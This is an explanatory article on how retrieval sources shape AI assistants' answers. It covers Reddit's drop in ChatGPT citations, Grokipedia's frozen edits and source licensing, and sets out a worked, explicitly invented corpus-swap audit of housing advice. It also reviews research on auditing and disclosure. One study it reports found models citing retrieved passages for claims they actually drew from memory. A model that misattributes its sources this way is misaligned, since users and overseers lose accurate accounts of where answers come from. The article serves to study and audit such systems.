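This explanation has two weaknesses. The change came six days before the sharper drop, as Search Engine Journal notes, and it also looks too small. The average number of searches per answer rose from about 1.08 to 1.83 on the same day, so ChatGPT was running more unrestricted searches per answer than before, roughly 1.5. Reddit should therefore have had more chances to appear, unless ChatGPT had begun taking most of its citations from the restricted searches.

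OpenAI may have made ChatGPT less likely to choose Reddit, which Promptwatch considers the obvious explanation. Willison found no sign of a new instruction against using Reddit in ChatGPT's hidden prompt, but OpenAI could have made the change elsewhere in the system. Another suggested explanation is that Reddit caused the drop by requiring logins on the old version of its site, but it did so in July, weeks before the drop.

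Promptwatch also warns that a fault in its data collection could have affected the figures, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Brandlight's similar result makes that less likely. But both firms rely on what ChatGPT shows its users, so a change in how it displays sources could have misled both.

The fall was much steeper in ChatGPT than in Google's products. Brandlight concludes that only ChatGPT changed, but its evidence for Google is the total number of citations to all sites, which could stay steady while citations to Reddit fell. Promptwatch, which counts Reddit separately, found a fall of 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode.

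The 2025 drop in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit may have resulted from a change at Google. That September, Google stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. Kevin Indig, an adviser to the software review site G2, argued that this probably cut off the firms that sell search results to OpenAI from lower-ranked pages, where Reddit threads often appear. Semrush doubted that this could explain the whole drop and suggested that OpenAI had also rebalanced its sources. ChatGPT's citations of Wikipedia fell at about the same time, which gives some support to Semrush's view, since Wikipedia usually ranks near the top of Google's results and should have lost little from the change. If Indig was right, however, ChatGPT's sources changed without anyone at OpenAI deciding to change them.

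ChatGPT's citations of other sites have also swung widely. seoClarity recorded sudden drops in March and April 2026, followed by a rebound in May. In November, *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported that citations had fallen by up to 90% for major publishers whose Google rankings had stayed stable.

### Whether the answers changed

The Promptwatch and Brandlight figures count citations and do not show whether ChatGPT's answers changed after the fall. An answer can stay the same after ChatGPT stops citing a source, because another site has the same information or because the model learned it in training. Reddit's public discussions have been online for nearly two decades and may have influenced ChatGPT through training, in which case it can use information from them without citing them.

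Mohanadasan's data in *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* suggest that ChatGPT's answer is often determined before it reads any sources. Brands that ChatGPT included in its first search query appeared in 68.9% of the final answers, compared with 2.1% for brands that turned up only in the search results. In 86 cases, ChatGPT recommended a brand without opening that brand's website.

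This comparison probably understates the influence of retrieval. The brands in the first query are likely to be the best-known candidates, while search results mention many others in passing. The first group would therefore do better even if ChatGPT read every page carefully. A fairer test would be to remove particular pages from the results and ask the same question again.

Ning's comparison of two slices of a web corpus came closer to such a test. Most factual answers stayed the same when the slice changed, so they would probably stay the same if a single site were lost. Advice may be more sensitive to changes in sources, as the three different answers about Long COVID suggest.

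The effect would also depend on what replaced Reddit. Across several chatbots, Brandlight found that citations to LinkedIn rose by 34% and to Instagram by 12% in the same week, while citations to YouTube fell. *Reddit lost 86% of its ChatGPT citations. Here’s who actually took them* suggests that companies' product documentation gained the most citations on ChatGPT. If a manufacturer's help pages replaced its customers' complaints, answers about its products would presumably become more flattering. But the tenant with the broken heating might get better advice if a charity's guide replaced the forum.

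These are guesses, but the firms could test them. To count citations, they had to collect ChatGPT's answers to the same kinds of question before and after August 14. If they kept the text, they could check whether the recommendations changed along with the links. They could use answers from the weeks before the drop to estimate how much recommendations normally vary.

### An encyclopedia that stopped updating

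A source can also change, or fail to change, while its citation share stays the same. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. A language model writes the articles and decides whether to accept readers' corrections. A typical decision once took about three minutes, but DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the decisions stopped around April 24, 2026.

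They examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found none that Grokipedia had accepted or rejected in the previous three months. To check whether Grokipedia was changing articles in some other way, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after April 24. None of the main text had changed. The article on SpaceX still didn't mention that the company had sold shares to the public in June.

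Klonick and DiResta argue that a frozen encyclopedia can keep supplying other assistants with information that looks authoritative. They point to an estimate of 356,000 citations to Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. But the search software company Ahrefs published that estimate in March, before the freeze, so it doesn't show whether assistants kept using Grokipedia after April. They may well have, since the articles stayed online. Even in March, Wikipedia had about 70 times as many citations.

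The freeze lasted about five months. On September 30, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grokipedia's model was checking some articles again and processing suggestions. The next day, Sina's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported a redesigned version with a fuller page of recent edits.

An earlier episode may matter more for framing. On March 14, Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its articles en masse. An assistant that cited the same article the day before and the day after could have read two different accounts, and a count of citations would not have shown the change. The rewrite also disrupted the edit log, which began listing many accepted corrections as rejected, even where DiResta and Robertson found them in the text. Wikipedia, by contrast, keeps a public record of every edit, so a researcher can recover the version an assistant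 would have found on a given day.

### Deals and blocks

An assistant can read a website only if the site allows its crawler (a program that collects pages) or the AI company has other access, such as a licence. Reddit has licensed its data to both OpenAI and Google for a reported $60 million to $70 million each, according to Klonick and DiResta. OpenAI's deal gives it posts in real time, but the public doesn't know how much of this material is used for training and how much for search. The August fall suggests that licensing a source doesn't ensure that the company's assistant will cite it.

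Companies without a deal with Reddit are losing other ways to get its data. Reddit sued several data-scraping companies and the AI search company Perplexity in October 2025. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) criticises the lawsuit as a threat to open access. A year later Reddit announced that it would retire its RSS feeds, which let software follow new posts, and close its older public data interface by March 2027. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that Reddit will keep its existing agreements.

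On October 29, 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told shareholders that visitors would have to log in to read most of the site. The homepage will stay open, according to *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026). Reddit planned to test the change outside the United States first and had not decided how much of a thread logged-out visitors would see.

Reddit's stated reasons for its logged-in-only plan include protecting its data, raising engagement and responding to lost search traffic (Everything-PR's *Reddit Logged-In Only Plan*, 2026). Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, said most scraping happens through logged-out access. He attributed much of the lost traffic to Google's AI answers, which push links to other sites down the page. Assistants that use a site's content without sending it readers can therefore give its owner a reason to block their access.

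Other publishers charge for access. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes two models: an AI company pays either a flat fee for everything or a fee for each page it collects, as in the internet company Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl. Paying by the page gives the AI company a reason to collect fewer pages or to prefer free ones.

Paywalls could have a similar effect, because an assistant without a subscription may retrieve only the opening of an article. If only the news outlets on one political side charged for access, the free outlets on the other side would probably supply more of the passages. Two companies' assistants built on the same model could also give the tenant different advice because only one company had paid for access to the forum.

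## How an overseer could test for bias from the corpus

The missing experiment is a corpus swap that tests whether legislation shifts answers from practical steps towards legal duties. The studies described so far provide most of what it needs. The example below uses housing advice in England, where the legislation and the charities' guides are both public. All its results are invented.

### Choosing the questions

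The auditor needs real questions, ideally a random sample from the assistant's own logs or from a law clinic's enquiries, with spelling mistakes and irrelevant details left in. Questions that an auditor makes up tend to be too tidy, and their wording can influence the framing of the answer. For example, "What are my landlord's obligations?" already calls for an answer about legal duties, before the corpus has had any effect. The auditor should also fix the sample and the scoring rules before seeing any answers, as Magesh and colleagues did with their questions.

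An auditor learns less from thirty questions about boilers than from thirty questions about different problems, because the answers to similar questions tend to shift together. The auditor should therefore record which questions are related and account for these groups in the statistics.

### Four sets of answers

The same model then answers every question under four conditions:

- with passages from housing legislation;
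- with passages from practice guidance;
- with both collections in one corpus;
- without retrieval.

The main comparison is between legislation and guidance. Answers without retrieval show how the model frames housing problems on its own. Answers from the combined corpus show what happens when the retriever chooses between both kinds of text, as it does in most current legal products.

In a corpus swap test, only the corpus should change. The two collections should cover the same topics and be current to the same date, since an out-of-date guide would change the advice for reasons unrelated to framing. The instruction to use only the supplied passages can't apply to the no-retrieval runs, which have no passages, so comparisons with those answers are slightly less controlled.

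Each question needs several answers per condition. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), where answers are marked right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the overall score. With four answers to each of 200 questions under four conditions, the audit would produce 3,200 answers.

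Averaging helps most when the auditor also compares conditions question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, on a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models' scores had to differ by 11 percentage points to be significantly different when treated as separate samples. Pairing the scores by question or averaging repeated answers reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

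Turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, would take less compute. Miller advises against this because it changes the behavior being tested, so an audit should use the temperature that users get.

### Scoring the answers blind

Raters count the sentences in each answer that say what someone should, must or may do (action sentences), and how many of those say the law requires or forbids the action (duty sentences). The score, or duty share, is the number of duty sentences divided by the number of action sentences.

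In the invented answer based on the housing statute, "Your landlord must keep the heating in repair" is a duty sentence. The sentence about a court ordering the work is an action sentence, but it states a power. The sentence about leases of under seven years is not an action sentence because it contains no instruction, duty or power. One of the two action sentences is therefore a duty sentence, which gives a duty share of 0.50. The answer based on the charity's guide has three action sentences and no duty sentences, so its share is 0.

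Some sentences will be hard to classify. For example, "Keep paying your rent" reflects a legal duty but reads as practical advice. A rule based on wording would count it as a step. The auditor needs to write such rules down, and two people should score a sample independently to measure how often they agree.

The share alone can also mislead. An answer with two duties and two practical steps scores 0.50. Adding two duties raises the score to 0.67, and so does deleting one step, but deleting the step is worse for the tenant. The auditor should report both counts, along with whether the first action sentence is a duty or a step, because some readers stop reading there. Refusals contain nothing to score, so the auditor should count them separately, as in the stance score for political answers.

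Raters shouldn't know which corpus produced an answer, so the auditor shuffles the answers and removes links, citations and the names of sources. Raters will often guess correctly anyway, since an answer that lists many duties probably came from the statutes. But without a label, they have less reason to rate ambiguous sentences according to what they expect from a corpus.

Scoring 3,200 answers by hand would take weeks, so most auditors would want a language model to do most of it. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had a model judge search results with web addresses and source names removed. The model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65 to 0.75, against 0.67 to 0.72). But it was checking whether a hotel, product or paper met a user's requirements, so an auditor would have to compare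 the model with human annotators again on duty sentences.

### Working out the difference

For each question, the auditor averages the four duty shares in each condition, then subtracts the guidance average from the legislation average. If the tenant's question averages 0.50 with legislation and 0.10 with guidance, the difference is 0.40. Other questions may have a zero or negative difference.

Suppose that over all 200 questions the mean share is 0.62 with legislation and 0.31 with guidance, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.40. Miller's formulas for paired comparisons then give:

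Mean difference = 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31

Standard error = 0.40 / √200 ≈ 0.028

95% interval = 0.31 ± (1.96 × 0.028) ≈ 0.25 to 0.37

In an answer with ten action sentences, about six would state a duty with the legislation in the corpus, compared with about three with the guidance. A difference that large would be hard to attribute to chance. With 200 questions, the audit would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.08.

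The calculation treats the questions as independent. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions concerned the same passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. If the housing questions were as closely related, the interval would be about 0.14 to 0.48. The invented difference would still be distinguishable from zero, but a difference of 0.10 would not.

Random variation between answers widens the interval but doesn't systematically shift the mean difference, because positive and negative variations tend to cancel. But it can raise a count of changed answers, such as the one in Ning's study of two slices of a web corpus. An auditor who wants to identify which questions' answers shifted still needs to compare two batches of answers from the same corpus.

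Suppose too that the mean share is 0.45 without retrieval and 0.55 with the combined corpus. Legislation would have raised the model's usual share by 0.17 and guidance would have lowered it by 0.14, so neither corpus would be neutral. The combined result would be much closer to the legislation result, and the auditor could look at the retrieved passages to see why. If most came from statutes, the ranking would be the likely cause. If they were evenly split, the statutes probably influenced the model more.

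Four conditions allow six comparisons, and the more comparisons an auditor makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance, so it helps to name the main comparison in advance. A repeated-measures analysis of variance, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models, can test all four conditions together. With only two conditions, it gives the same result as the paired comparison above.

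### Asking experts which framing was needed

A difference of 0.31 wouldn't by itself establish that the corpus caused bias, because the questions might justify the difference. To find out whether they do, the auditor should consult housing lawyers or advice workers, and preferably both, since lawyers may be quicker than advice workers to see a legal question.

The experts should read each question before they see any answers, because a fluent answer can make its own framing seem natural. They decide whether the person asking first needs practical steps, first needs to know the legal position, or would be served well by either. Suppose they judge that 120 questions need practical steps first, 50 need the legal position first, and 30 could open either way. If the answers from legislation open with a duty for 80 of the 120 practical questions, the legislation has produced a slant that those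 questions don't justify. The guidance would also have produced an unjustified slant if its answers opened with a practical step for 35 of the 50 legal questions, and people who needed to know their rights would have to read further to find them.

Experts will disagree about some questions, and the auditor should report how many. An automated score can't easily replace their judgment. *What the Scores Miss* (2026) describes a drafting tool that finds relevant sentences from past judgments for British judges. Its developers tested four versions of the search and graded the results with the help of a legal expert. The version with the best grades had a lower average similarity score than the runner-up (0.654 against 0.669). Many of the results with the highest scores repeated the judge's draft almost word for word, which made them useless as analogies. The test used only eight pieces of text,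 but it shows that useless results can get high similarity scores.

### Why accuracy and faithfulness scores miss the shift

All three invented answers about the broken heating would score well for faithfulness, and also for relevance because each is about broken heating. RAGAS, a common set of automatic measures for RAG systems, includes both scores, but Yang and colleagues note that none of its measures directly detects a slant. Accuracy scores don't directly detect one either. The graders in the study by Magesh and colleagues, for example, had no category for what an answer told the client to do.

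More detailed marking schemes can favor one framing outright. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal assistants, includes instructions for filtering examples of legal advice to ordinary people. An answer gets 5 out of 5 for citation if it names a specific provision and 1 if it cites no law, and the reviewer must not consider whether the citation is right. The charity's advice to the tenant would get a 1. The grading instructions in *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark for privacy, safety and security advice, are more practical. They describe a response that tells someone who is being harassed to collect evidence, block accounts, report them and contact support organisations. An auditor who borrowed either scheme would partly decide which corpus was better before running the test.

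### Removing one document at a time

A swap test can't identify which document caused a shift. The simplest way to look for it is to remove one passage from the prompt, generate the answers again and see whether the duty share changes. If an answer leads with the landlord's duty when the prompt has all five passages, but with a letter to the landlord when section 11 is removed, section 11 probably mattered. Testing all five passages takes six sets of answers per question, and each set needs repeats.

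The auditor can also remove the document from the corpus instead of from the prompt, in which case the retriever replaces it with the next-best passage. This shows what users would see if someone deleted the document, which is often more useful to whoever maintains the corpus.

Both methods can miss an influential passage if another passage contains the same information. Suppose section 11 and a ministry's summary of it both state the landlord's duty. Removing only one may not change the answer, so each looks unimportant, even though removing both would change it substantially. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of explanations based on removal. A sensible remedy is to remove passages in groups, such as every passage that states the duty.

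Another remedy, used by the 2024 method ContextCite, is to repeatedly remove random sets of passages and use the results to estimate how much each passage contributes. ContextCite usually measures how likely the model is to produce the original answer from the remaining passages, which takes less computation than generating and scoring a new answer each time.

### Tracing a claim to a passage

A citation doesn't reliably show where a claim came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this by replacing a figure in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking the question again. If the model gave the false figure, it had used the passages. If it gave the original figure, which no longer appeared in them, it had relied on its memory.

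Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those answers still included a citation. The share of answers from memory depends on how the researchers changed the date. For one model, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was over a century away, perhaps because the more distant dates were less plausible. An earlier version of the test left the true date in the titles of some passages, which roughly doubled the apparent share.

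Abbas and colleagues then compared ten methods of telling the two kinds of answer apart without editing the passages. The table gives average scores for four of them. The score is the chance that a method ranks a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the method measures | Average score |
|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed figure | 0.79 |
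| How much they change its probabilities over the whole sentence | 0.70 |
| How much removing one passage changes the claim's probability | 0.61 |
| Whether any passage appears to support the claim | 0.51 |

ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested. The comparison is a little unfair to removal-based methods, which measure how much a passage contributes to an answer, not whether the model had already learned the answer. The result for the last method is more worrying, because checking whether passages support a claim is the standard way to verify citations. The researchers had removed the original figure from every passage, and the checker still failed to detect that it was missing.

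Even the best method isn't ready for use. When it flagged claims as coming from memory, at least 55% of the flags were wrong. It also needs the model's probabilities for individual words, which the companies behind leading closed models don't provide.

An answer's framing is harder to trace to a source than a date is, because framing depends on what the whole answer includes and in what order. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system that writes an answer first and then lists only the documents that directly support its claims. This cut the average list from 5.00 documents to 2.31 without changing the quality of the answers. Such a list would omit a document that led the model to treat a problem as a legal dispute but supported no particular claim.

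An auditor could adapt the substitution test to framing. A lawyer would change "The landlord must repair the boiler" to "Ask the landlord to repair the boiler, which is their responsibility" in one passage, and the auditor would check whether the assistant's answers changed in the same way. No one appears to have tried this, and it would be hard to keep the legal meaning exactly the same.

### Framing that the model adds

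Models also change the framing of what they read. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the source, including descriptions that had become recommendations. For example, a finding that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from a therapy might become a recommendation to use it. The most common change, however, was from a statement about a measured number of people to one about people in general.

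The models' summaries of articles were nearly five times as likely to contain a broad conclusion as human experts' summaries. The results varied greatly by model, and the Claude models' summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the abstracts. Asking the models for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely. The odds of a broad conclusion were about 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, which is another reason to run an audit at the temperature that users get. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

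In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that small, older models changed the sentiment of a text in about 22% of summaries, for instance from positive to neutral.

The effect may grow when one model passes text to another, as in some agentic systems. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent a short news article through a chain of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each with instructions to pass on the important parts. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places survived better than hedges, quotations and percentages. In related tests, texts that began with different degrees of certainty ended up moderately confident. Few real systems pass text on 100 times, but in legal advice a lost hedge could be the condition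 that decides whether a rule applies.

An auditor can separate the model's contribution from the corpus's by scoring the retrieved passages with the same rules as the answers. Suppose the duty share is 0.90 in the legislation passages and 0.62 in the answers based on them, and 0.10 in the guidance passages and 0.31 in the answers based on those. The model would then have softened the legislation and made the guidance more legalistic, so the difference between the answers would understate the difference between the sources.

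### How source labels affect models

The name attached to a passage can change how a model uses it. Song and colleagues tested 12 models as search agents for shopping, hotels and academic papers. When they swapped the web addresses of two items that met the same requirements, the models chose an item more often under the address they preferred. The average increase ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of search. Models usually chose the worse of two items when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site they avoided.

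*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models by giving them two conflicting facts from invented sources. The models generally favored facts from government bodies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Repeating the less favored source's claim could reverse the preference.

These findings matter most for the combined corpus. An Act of Parliament has an official label that a charity's guide lacks, so a model might follow the Act because of its label rather than its content. The auditor can test this by hiding the labels, or by swapping them without changing the text. The auditor should hide web addresses as well as names, because in Song and colleagues' study the address alone accounted for most of the effect in nearly every model. The auditor should also remove duplicates, or the model may follow a rule because it appears on ten pages.

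If the labels stay, their wording should be consistent. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models often judged a source's prestige differently depending on whether its age appeared as a number of years or as a founding date.

Most tenants would want an assistant to trust a statute over an anonymous post when stating the law, so a preference for official sources isn't necessarily a fault. It becomes a problem when it also determines whether the tenant gets any practical help.

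Labels can also influence a model that scores the answers. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements, with and without a stated author. All four agreed less when told the author was from China. In one case, the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the stated author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". A model that scores duty sentences should therefore see no more about an answer's source than a human rater does.

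### What each overseer can test

An overseer's access to the system determines how much of this testing they can do. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data. Grey-box access covers the system around the model, including its logs, instructions and retrieval store. Black-box access is limited to the system's inputs and outputs.

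For this audit, control of the corpus matters more than access to the model's weights. A legal publisher that builds an assistant on another company's model has only grey-box access, but it can still run all four conditions, remove documents and swap labels. The model's developer can see the word probabilities, which help with tracing, but may never have seen the publisher's library.

An organisation that buys an assistant usually can't replace the vendor's corpus, although some products let users choose or exclude sources. But it has its own files and its users' questions, which a vendor's tests would miss. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) proposes that such organisations use this knowledge to test systems continuously, even when they can't inspect the model. For example, a council could compare an assistant's answers before and after adding its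 housing leaflets.

Outsiders have the least access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they can often only send questions to a model and read the answers, and even this depends on the developer's permission. They can measure a finished product's duty share, compare it with competing products and monitor its citations, but they can't tell whether the corpus caused any difference they find.

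| Overseer | What it controls | What it can test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the assistant | Corpus, retriever and instructions | All four conditions, document removal and label swaps | Customers' own files and how people use the answers |
| Deploying organisation | Its users' questions, its files and any source settings | The effect of its own documents and of the sources it can switch off | The rest of the vendor's library and the ranking |
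| Outsider | Its own questions | The framing of finished products, over time and against rivals | The cause of any difference |

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that no single group sees everything. Outside researchers and users sometimes notice behavior that never appears in a developer's tests.

An outsider can get around some of these limits by building a substitute system. Housing legislation and charities' guides are on the open web, and anyone can rent a leading model or download an open one, so a university could run the whole four-condition audit without a vendor's help. The audit would show how such corpora affect the model tested, but it would be weaker evidence about a commercial product with a different retriever and hidden instructions.

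Every overseer should keep dated copies of the questions, answers, settings and, where possible, the corpus. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that companies can update a model without telling anyone, so someone who repeats a test may be testing a different system. Outsiders cannot reliably confirm which version they tested.

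## What is disclosed about sources, and whether disclosure helps

Outsiders usually have to use an assistant's answers to infer what it searched. The company that runs it could disclose this by citing sources in each answer, describing the whole corpus, announcing changes to it, or opening its logs to an auditor. Citations are now common, but the other three seem much rarer. Experiments so far give little reason to expect ordinary users to notice a slanted corpus just because a company disclosed more about it.

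### Four kinds of disclosure

| Disclosure | What people learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in an answer | Which pages the answer links to | Which pages the system rejected or could never find |
| Description of the corpus | Which collections the assistant can search, and how old they are | How the retriever ranks them |
| Notice of a change | That a source has arrived, left or stopped updating | Whether the answers changed |
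| Logs for an auditor | The search, the passages retrieved and their order | What the corpus lacks |

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested an Icelandic public information service before the country's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. The service answered 287 questions twice, once from its own archive and once from the open web. The evaluation found a large gap between the two, which no reader of a single answer could have seen. Experts objected to at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed (35%), nearly always because they found it untrustworthy or irrelevant. Usually only one of the five experts reviewed each answer, so the figure is approximate.

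Readers could have followed the same links and made the same objections. But they couldn't have known from a single answer that the web answers never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. To notice that, someone would have to count citations across hundreds of answers and know which source to expect. Checking sources one at a time can also miss a one-sided answer, because each source may be sound while all of them support the same side.

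A link doesn't show who or what wrote the page either. Mowafak Allaham's audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity found that about 16% of cited sources were AI-generated, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

The Icelandic archive held about 670 relevant articles from 2011 to 2013, and nobody had updated them since. Disclosing this in one sentence would have warned readers not to rely on the archive's answers about recent events.

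The web answers would have been harder to describe honestly. The service's operators instructed the model to prefer a list of trusted sites, so they could have announced that it favored trusted sources. That would have described their intentions much better than the system's behavior, because when the researchers tested the list, it raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%.

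The project also suggests that companies should announce more than changes to the corpus. In another run a few days later, with the same model and questions and a nearly identical prompt, the model cited RÚV 50 times, about 4% of all citations. The researchers had changed the format in which the model listed its sources, and they can't tell whether the difference came from the format or from the few days between runs. Nobody had added RÚV to the sources the system could search, so a company that had promised to announce only such additions would not have had to disclose the shift.

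Logs of every passage the system retrieved could have answered part of this question, because an auditor could have checked whether RÚV's pages were never retrieved or were retrieved but passed over for other pages. But a company can log only what its suppliers let it see. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares their company's system for Chinese official documents with a hosted retrieval service, and reports that the operator could not inspect any filtering inside the hosted service's ranking program. Logs also contain users' questions, which may concern debts or illnesses, so companies have a good reason to show the logs to an auditor instead of publishing them.

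### What products disclose now

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should I Trust This?* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini commonly provide links with their answers. They add that AI systems sometimes misrepresent or invent sources.

Some products' public pages also describe the corpus, including those mentioned earlier for GOV.UK Chat, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. A law firm can learn from the two legal publishers' pages whether an assistant can search practice guidance at all, but not what proportion of the passages that reach the model are statutes or guidance.

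Thomson Reuters' customers can compare old help pages to detect some changes, such as the practice-guidance feature's apparent new access to primary law. ChatGPT's users had no comparable pages to check when its citations of Reddit fell sharply.

Business customers can ask for more in their contracts. Sidley warns that losing access to retrieved material can immediately impair a live system, and recommends continuity terms, such as a right to switch to other sources. Its recommendations protect the business that deploys the assistant, but they don't include telling users when a source disappears.

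Wang and colleagues' system provides unusually detailed citations. Each claim has a marker pointing to the clause that supports it, and every answer begins with a notice to consult the original text. If the evidence doesn't settle a question, the system identifies what information is missing. It also tracks which version of a document is in force and tries to exclude repealed rules before they reach the model.

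If the filtering software misreads a date or a region, it can remove the right document, and the reader will see no citation to suggest that the document existed. The system scored 97.7 on 200 questions, and the hosted service scored 88.1. But the company tested its own product, and the two systems used different retrievers and models, so the scores don't show that better citations improved the answers.

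### Which rules reach retrieval sources

None of the main European, British or professional rules plainly requires an assistant to tell users what it can and can't search. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest. On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Act, a category for search services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, designated services must assess and mitigate "the systemic risks stemming from their service and algorithmic systems", including risks to elections and fundamental rights. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties.

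Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the quoted words cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, even though they don't mention sources. The Act lists media pluralism among the interests at risk, and its preamble identifies algorithmic amplification and curation as a cause of systemic risk. On this reading, OpenAI would have to consider how its choice of sources affects publishers' visibility, but it wouldn't have to tell users which sources an answer had left out.

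Researchers may gain more than users do. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risk, while other researchers will have a right to publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface. The interface doesn't show passages that ChatGPT retrieved and rejected, so presumably only vetted researchers might obtain them. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites.

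The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web in response to prompts, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unclear whether the duties also cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching. The threshold of 45 million users leaves a larger gap for retrieval sources, because a specialist legal assistant or a small country's government chatbot will never reach it.

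The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". This requirement doesn't cover documents that a system retrieves after training, so a company could comply fully and then connect its model to any document collection. The Act also requires companies to make clear to chatbot users that they are dealing with an AI, but this disclosure doesn't include where the answers come from.

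Competition law affects which sources assistants can obtain. Search Engine Journal reports that, under an EU decision from July 2026, chatbots with search functions can qualify for Google's search data if they meet the legal definition of a search engine. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, a designation that covers AI Overviews and AI Mode. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of these AI features and requiring Google to attribute the content it uses. These proposals would mainly protect publishers. Readers would see credit for the sites that remained, but would not learn which sites had opted out.

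The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises that lawyers need a "reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the AI tools they use. That seems to include knowing whether a tool searches court decisions or only practice guidance, but the association can't require vendors to disclose this.

The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England issued a warning notice about the misuse of AI in August 2026, and that AI hallucinations had reached the profession's disciplinary tribunal. Checking for invented cases is essential, but it doesn't reveal omissions. A lawyer who verified every citation in one assistant's answer could still miss California's death knell doctrine, which the answer left out.

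### Whether people notice a slant

In two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, 2,582 people wrote about societal issues with an AI tool that offered biased autocomplete suggestions. The attitudes they expressed afterwards moved towards the tool's position. According to the abstract on beSpacific, most participants were unaware of the bias and its influence, and warning them before or after they used the tool did not reduce the effect.

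These experiments tested writing suggestions, not retrieval. Similar suggestions influenced people less when presented as static text, so an ordinary chatbot answer might also influence readers less.

Warnings had a clearer effect in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The 2,144 American participants each held a common economic misconception, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They discussed it with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them of the view held by academic economists.

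Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned against their own party. Their beliefs changed 23% less than those of people who saw no warning. A stronger version added facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party. It reduced the change by 28%. Both warnings had significantly more effect than a general notice that AI systems may be biased.

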